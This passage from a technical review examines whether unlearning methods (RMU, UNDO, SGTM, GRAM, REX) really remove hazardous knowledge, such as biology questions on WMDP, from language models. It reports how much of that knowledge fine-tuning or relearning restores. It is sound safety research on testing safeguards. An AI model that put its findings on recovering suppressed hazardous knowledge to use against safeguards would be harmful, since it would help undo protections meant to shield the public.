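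A larger internal change didn't mean a deeper removal either. Across the 11 retrained Llama-3.1-8B models, those whose sensitivity to hazardous text had shifted most tended to recover more knowledge (rank correlation 0.65). Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a model can only regain knowledge it has lost.

The class depends on the model as well as the method. RMU was partially localised on the Llama models, collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B and a no-op on Qwen3-32B, where it didn't lower the biology score. Size alone is unlikely to explain the failure on Qwen, because RMU worked on Yi-34B in 2024. The settings may not have suited Qwen.

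Subtler damage can leave everything a model knows intact but make it bad at learning. The model will then do well on a relearning test simply because it learns poorly. Li, Tao and colleagues demonstrated this with defences that train a model to withstand simulated relearning while keeping its answers on retained facts close to those of a reference model. In one version the reference stays fixed, so the training penalises every change that further learning would cause, including useful ones. In the other, the reference receives the same simulated update as the defended model, so the training doesn't penalise changes common to both. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B with both defences at their strongest setting, where the new task was sorting news stories by topic.

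| Defence | Score on forgotten facts after retraining | Accuracy on the new task after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 82.0% |
| Fixed reference | 9.7 | 74.4% |
| Updated reference | 11.3 | 84.6% |

The two defences are almost equally good at preventing relearning, but the model with the fixed reference scores ten points lower on the new task. Its score on forgotten facts is low partly because it learns less of everything. A relearning test can detect this only if the tester also trains the model on something harmless and new.

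### Starting from fresh or filtered weights

The logic network results suggest that unlearned knowledge survives in the old weights, so one remedy is to replace those weights. This worked in the 2025 distillation experiments by Lee and colleagues described earlier, where copies that started from random weights were slow to relearn the removed knowledge.

Retraining a large model from random weights takes a lot of computation, so a method called UNDO offers a compromise. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method, adds random noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights, and then trains the noisy copy to imitate the unlearned model. More noise destroys more of the leftover knowledge but leaves more damage for the training to repair. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data,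 while using 60–80% of the computation. UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP. Its main drawback is that it takes far more computation than ordinary unlearning, which uses only a tiny fraction of what the original training took.

If material is filtered out of the training data, the model never learns it, so there is no leftover knowledge to return. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what earlier defences added after training had withstood.

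The result also gives an auditor a rough estimate of how much training a model of about seven billion parameters needs to learn this subject if it has never encountered it. If an unlearned model of similar size can answer questions on the subject again after a tiny fraction of that training, it almost certainly never lost the knowledge.

### Comparing internal representations

A relearning test requires extra training, and a company may not want outsiders to retrain its model. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (November 2026), Zhou, Zhu and Liu propose a check that needs no training and instead compares the activations of the original and unlearned models on the same inputs. They argue that checking outputs alone is not enough, because a dishonest provider can pass such checks without changing the model's internals.

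The verifier runs both models on the examples that should have been forgotten and on a comparison group of equal size that should not. For each example it measures four things: whether different activations are now the largest, how far the activation vector has turned, whether the example has new nearest neighbours, and whether it has become less typical of its class. It accepts the claim of unlearning only if at least two of these have changed more for the forgotten examples than a random regrouping of the examples would explain. Without the comparison group, accuracy in one experiment fell from 99.1% to 84.2%.

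In image classifiers, the method gave the right verdict 98.9% of the time for requests to forget a whole class and 94.9% of the time for requests to forget individual images. Its verdicts also depended on how much of a request the provider had carried out. The verifier accepted 99.6% of cases when retraining left out the whole requested class, but 6.8% when retraining left out only a quarter of that class's images.

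This verifier tests whether a provider carried out the requested operation, not whether the knowledge can return. It accepts some models treated with approximate methods, and its accuracy figures don't depend on how fast those models would relearn. For example, RMU's loss is designed to displace activations on hazardous text and leave other activations alone, so a version of this verifier for language models would probably accept a model treated with RMU. Yet the knowledge that RMU hides comes back almost completely after a little training. The verifier does have one advantage over ablating single units, which is that it checks whole layers, so no one has to guess which unit to switch off.

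### What a relearning test needs

The most important requirement is a control model that never learned the concept. If T_unlearned is the amount of training the unlearned model needs to reach a given score, and T_control is the amount the control needs, the saving is

1 − T_unlearned / T_control

In the logic networks, with the distilled networks as the control, the saving is 1 − 7/17, or 59%, after gradient ascent and 41% after the task-vector method. Full removal would produce a saving near zero. A negative saving means the unlearned model is harder to train on the subject than a model without knowledge of it. The cause may be deliberate resistance to relearning or general damage, and training both models on an unrelated task helps to tell which. For a fair comparison, the control should match the unlearned model in size, design and general ability.

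The tester also has to state how much data and training were used and how many training settings were tried, because a claim that a model "resists relearning" means little without these details. Li, Tao and colleagues report the worst result over several learning rates and training lengths. Ataee and Triantafillou used a single mild setting and acknowledge that a stronger one would recover more. Their figures can be used to rank methods, but they don't put an upper limit on what an attacker could restore.

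The test should use more than one kind of training data. Training on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others shows whether the others were still in the weights. Training on harmless text about related subjects shows whether an ordinary customer could bring the knowledge back by accident. Unrelated text is the mildest test, so recovery from it suggests that the suppression is very shallow. The distilled logic networks relearned a clause quickly from one kind of data and not at all from another, so failure to recover with one kind doesn't rule out recovery with another.

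If a model recovers facts that appear nowhere in the further training data and can't be worked out from it, the training can't have taught them. If the data do contain the answers, the model may simply have learned them again, as any capable model could with enough training. The control accounts for this because both models train on the same text. The recovery in the place-name study, however, may only reflect new learning.

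The objection does point to a limit of unlearning. Even after complete removal, an attacker needs no more work to restore the knowledge than to teach it to a model that never had it, unless developers also make the model resist being taught.

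## Models trained to keep a concept in chosen units

Most of the problems with ablation described so far arise because nobody chose which units would store a concept, so an auditor has to search for them. Whoever trains the network could choose those units in advance. If training on biology text changes only certain neurons and attention heads, deleting them afterward should remove what the network learned from that text. This is the strongest case for removing a concept by ablating units. But because ablation is the removal method here, an auditor needs other evidence that the removal worked.

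### How gradient masking works

Training computes a gradient for each batch of text, which shows how to change every weight to reduce the prediction error on that batch. In 2024, Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing to control which weights change. The developer sets parts of the gradient to zero depending on what the text is about, so that text on the target concept mainly changes a reserved part of the network.

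*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). This study is separate from the search for neuron groups in Llama-3.1-8B. SGTM reserves a few MLP neurons and one attention head in every layer. These units' weights are the forget weights, and all the others are the retain weights. The training text falls into three groups.

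| Text | While the network reads it | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target concept | Everything is on | Forget weights |
| Labelled as something else | Forget weights are set to zero | Retain weights |
| Unlabelled | Everything is on | All weights |

After training, the developer sets the forget weights to zero for good.

The 2024 version blocked the gradient at the activations of the other neurons, which has two drawbacks. First, the error signal can't reach earlier layers through those neurons, which distorts the learning of weights that should change. Second, text on the target concept can still change those neurons' outgoing weights, because the gradient for those weights is the neuron's activation times the error signal from above, which doesn't pass through the block. SGTM computes the whole gradient normally, then discards the part for the retain weights.

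If the forget units stay on while the model trains on ordinary text, deleting them later can harm the model, even if that text never changes them. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) showed this in *Memorization Sinks* by masking gradients so that repeated passages changed only reserved neurons and other text changed only the rest. Deleting the reserved neurons still harmed the model's predictions on new text, and the harm grew as training went on.

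The reason is that the other neurons had adapted to the reserved ones. Suppose the right output on some ordinary text is 1, and a reserved neuron contributes 0.3. The other neurons then learn to supply 0.7, so deleting the reserved neuron leaves an output of 0.7 even if the masking worked perfectly. If that neuron is off while the others learn, they have to supply the full 1. Ghosal and colleagues proved for a simple linear network that, without this precaution, deleting the reserved neuron doesn't give the same model as training without the passage.

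### Why unlabelled examples tend to follow

With perfect labels, a developer could filter out the unwanted text, but real labels are poor. According to Shilov and colleagues, one classifier for hazardous biology catches 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are relevant. Gradient routing is attractive mainly because unwanted text that nobody labelled still tends to change the reserved units, an effect known as absorption.

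This may happen because a neuron's outgoing weights change in proportion to its activation. Suppose labelled Spanish text has taught a forget neuron to respond to Spanish with an activation of 1, while a typical retain neuron responds with 0.1. Both neurons receive the same error signal at their outputs, so an unlabelled Spanish story will change the forget neuron's outgoing weights ten times as much, and the network will rely on that neuron even more for Spanish. Once the forget units predict Spanish well, the other units have less error to learn from.

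Shilov and colleagues tested this by measuring the size of the gradient relative to the size of the weights, without masking. Spanish text changed the forget weights much more than English text did. It changed the retain weights almost as much as English text did. If only the size of the changes mattered, the retain weights should have been learning a lot of Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the changes also matters, but they haven't tested this. The explanation is therefore plausible but incomplete, and a direct measurement of how much Spanish the retain weights learned is better evidence.

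### Removing Spanish

That measurement comes from a 64-million-parameter model trained on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish. In each of its 12 layers, Shilov and colleagues reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons for Spanish. They then removed the labels from a growing share of the Spanish stories.

A model can have a high loss on Spanish just because it gives every Spanish word a tiny probability. That would be suppression, like the kind that restoring one number undid in the small autoencoder. To rule this out, the researchers trained a bias for each of the 50,257 tokens after the ablation, to lower the Spanish loss as far as possible without hurting English. They did the same for the filtered models.

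Whenever some of the Spanish was unlabelled, SGTM removed Spanish better than either filtering or the 2024 version of gradient routing. With 1% unlabelled, its final loss on Spanish almost matched that of a model trained on no Spanish. But SGTM learned English more slowly than the filtered model, and its final English loss was about what the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training.

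To measure leakage, they trained ordinary models on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish, and looked for the amount that gave the same Spanish loss as the SGTM model:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for that loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens SGTM trained on

When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, a model trained with SGTM on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens ended up only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Its leakage, the second number divided by the first, was about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. With up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02.

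Leakage fell steadily over four model sizes from 8 million to 64 million parameters, although the reserved share of each layer shrank from 64 of 512 neurons to 64 of 2,048. This is encouraging, but leakage is a proportion, and the largest model trained for about eight times as many steps as the smallest. Its leakage would have to be less than an eighth as large for the total amount of leaked Spanish to fall. The total may matter more for hazardous knowledge, as Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow.

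### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The second experiment used a more realistic target, biology. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, where articles classified as biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. They reserved 1 of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each of 16 layers for biology. The labels covered whole articles, so biology in a medicine article, for example, went unlabelled. For comparison, a weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

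The table gives each model's loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 99% means that ordinary training would reach the same loss with 99% less computation.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The filtered models did better than normal on general subjects because they used the saved computation to train on more general text. SGTM slowed general learning by 5% or 6% (the paper gives both figures). It removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and kept much more of the related knowledge, but it lost far more of that knowledge than the weak filter did.

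In the relearning test, each model was trained on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model. The model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million biology tokens, the weakly filtered model 85 million, and both SGTM and the strictly filtered model 92 million. With the strictly filtered model as the control, leftover knowledge reduced the biology tokens needed by 86% for RMU and by about zero for SGTM.

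To check whether SGTM relearned biology slowly only because it was a worse model overall, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they stopped early, when their loss on general subjects matched SGTM's. SGTM still took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. But its loss fell faster at first, so some of the biology may have been removed only superficially.

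The SGTM model already had a compute penalty of 85% on biology before the ablation. Labelled biology could change only a small part of each layer, so the model never learned the subject well, and much of its final ignorance has little to do with the ablation. A looser version shows the ablation's effect more clearly. It reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology text change the embeddings and the outgoing weights of all the MLP neurons. Its penalty on biology was 30% before the ablation and 88% after, so the ablation removed most of the model's ability in biology, though less thoroughly than either filter did.

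### Separate modules for separate subjects

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small MLP for each restricted subject beside the main MLP in every layer:

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

E₁ is the main MLP, which is always on. Each of the others is a module for one subject, with a switch m that is 1 (on) or 0 (off). A developer could leave the virology module on for vetted researchers and off for everyone else. Training on virology text always updates the virology module and, with a chosen probability, also updates the shared weights. During training on ordinary text, a random module is sometimes also on, which trains the shared weights to work with or without it.

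The results depend heavily on the probability that restricted text changes the shared weights. Roland and colleagues varied this probability in a small model trained on children's stories, where the restricted subjects were story topics such as alien encounters. Each score in the table is the fraction of its full training that an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss, so a score of 1 is normal performance.

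| Training | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, probability 0 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| GRAM, probability 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GRAM, probability 1 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, because most of what helps predict one children's story also helps with another. In the GRAM version where restricted text always changed the shared weights, a little fine-tuning brought performance on the removed topics almost back to normal. In the version where it changed them 30% of the time, performance recovered no more than in the filtered models. The experimenters removed the topics from all three GRAM versions by switching off the same modules, so the difference must come from how the models were trained.

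The main experiments treated virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as restricted subjects, in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and both methods removed the restricted subjects more thoroughly in larger models. The results for 2 and 5 billion parameters come from one training run each. Fine-tuning also restored less of the removed knowledge in larger models, but every model was fine-tuned on the same half a million tokens of restricted text per subject, which is a smaller share of a larger model's training data. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data could recover some of the knowledge even from filtered models.

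When half the training text was unlabeled, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85. This fits the absorption account, but Roland and colleagues didn't test the mechanism directly.

A simpler method did about as well with full labels. The developer trains a model on filtered text, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each restricted subject. Removing the add-on restores exactly the filtered model, so there is no doubt that the ablation worked. But this method also scored 0.85 with half the labels missing, because the frozen model had learned from the unlabelled text.

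### Weaker forms of separation

Ghosal and colleagues wanted to remove memorised passages without losing what a model learns from them about language in general. In their method, 70% of the MLP neurons in each layer are shared and learn from all the training text. The remaining neurons are "memorisation sinks", and each passage switches on a fixed selection of them. These selections overlap because there are far fewer sinks than passages. Between repetitions of a passage, training on other text partly overwrites what the shared neurons memorised. The passage's sinks are off for much of that text, so they retain what they memorised.

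In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated passages and the loss on new ones. Much of the memorisation remained, and Ghosal and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could extract it. The method may also be a poor fit for hazardous knowledge, because a fact about a pathogen may appear in many differently worded documents, each of which would reinforce it in the shared neurons. On the biology task, Shilov and colleagues tested a version of SGTM that closely resembles memorisation sinks. Its balance between removing biology and keeping other knowledge was worse than either filter's.

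Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, put a concept in a single unit. They trained tiny autoencoders to compress colours into four or five numbers, and used about 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 to pull red towards the first of them. The added loss for a labelled example is

1 − ẑ·v

where ẑ is the compressed colour, scaled to length 1, and v is the chosen direction. The loss is zero when the two coincide.

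Zeroing the weights into and out of the "red" unit raised the reconstruction error on red by 0.33, about what guessing a random colour would give, and the error on cyan by 0.34. Cyan, the opposite of red, had presumably settled at the negative end of the same axis, since attracting red to a unit doesn't keep other colours away from it. When Fraser and Wielopolski added a term that pushed all colours away from that unit, so that only the labelled examples pulled towards it, zeroing it raised the error on red by 0.34 without harming the reconstruction of cyan.

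This is the only experiment here in which ablating one unit removes a concept cleanly. The unit was one of five in a network that handles only colours. The published result comes from the run with the most selective ablation on a shortlist drawn from 60 training runs, and selectivity varied considerably between runs. Fraser and Wielopolski also warn that confining a concept to one unit might help an attacker, since unusually small values inside the encoder could reveal which inputs relied on the ablated unit.

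### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

All these methods require training from scratch, so they can't be used on models that already exist. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge out of the existing weights of three open-weight models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs called experts, and a router picks a few for each token.

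REX adds eight experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts that the router picks more often for hazardous text than for ordinary text. It weakens the originals, then continues training with masks like SGTM's. Training on hazardous text changes only the new experts and the router, and the model processes ordinary text without the new experts. Extra losses train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies RMU to the remaining model.

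The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuned first with the experts attached, then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

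The effect of deleting the targeted experts is specific to them. In Intern-S2, deleting the same number of random original experts only lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 78.9%. But most of the knowledge remained after the targeted experts were deleted, and RMU accounts for much of the final drop in accuracy.

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row, because fine-tuning undid competing methods almost completely. That row describes a developer who fine-tunes the full model and deletes the experts just before release. Someone who downloads the released model has only the version without the experts, so the row above better shows what they could recover. Fine-tuning returned Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 almost exactly to their accuracy before RMU, but the effect of deleting the experts lasted in both models. The fine-tuning data was ordinary instruction text with the life-science parts removed, so the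 models probably didn't learn the answers from it.

Putting the experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 model raised its accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that the experts store the knowledge, and the experts may store some of it. But the rest of the model could still answer 62.9% of the questions before RMU disrupted it, so part of the gain may come from the restored experts letting the model bypass that disruption when it processes hazardous text.

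### Where the evidence of removal comes from

In one idealised case, the training rule alone would guarantee removal, with no need to test the finished model. Suppose every piece of text is correctly labelled, so SGTM has no unlabelled group. The retain weights then change only on ordinary text, with the forget weights at zero, so each change depends only on that text and the current retain weights. If the optimiser also leaves the retain weights unchanged on other batches, they would go through the same sequence of values as in a smaller network that started from the same values and was trained without the target text. Deleting the forget weights would therefore give retraining equivalence.

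Neither SGTM experiment comes close to this. Even with every Spanish story labelled, 75% of the English text was unlabelled, as was 90% of the non-biology text from Wikipedia. The forget units are active on unlabelled text, so they can influence what the retain weights learn. In the bilingual model, Spanish text also changed the embeddings, which the ablation left in place. The training rule gives good reason to expect removal, but how much of the concept remains has to be measured.

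A higher loss after deleting the reserved units shows that the model was using them, but it doesn't show that the remaining units lack the concept, as with the two-copy network. Measured results from GRAM's different training settings show the same limitation. The best evidence on whether the remaining units lack the concept is the leakage measurement for Spanish and the relearning comparison for biology, and both depend on control models that learned little or nothing of the target.

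None of the language-model methods relies on a single unit, either. SGTM deleted 768 neurons and 12 heads to remove Spanish, and 1,024 neurons and 16 heads to remove biology. In GRAM's 800-million-parameter model, each subject had 15,360 neurons of its own, and REX added 320 experts to Qwen3.5. The developers had reserved these units, so they knew which ones to delete together and didn't need any of them to matter individually.

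The evidence for thorough removal also comes mostly from small models. Shilov and colleagues note that their models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so they measured only prediction loss. Roland and colleagues did the same with models of up to 5 billion parameters. The much larger models in the REX experiments could be tested on WMDP, but they had already learned the hazardous material before any part of the model was reserved for it.

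An outside auditor also cannot tell from the finished weights whether the training rule was applied properly. A model would have the same empty units whether its developer labelled the data carefully or carelessly. The auditor would need the training records, or a relearning test with a suitable control.
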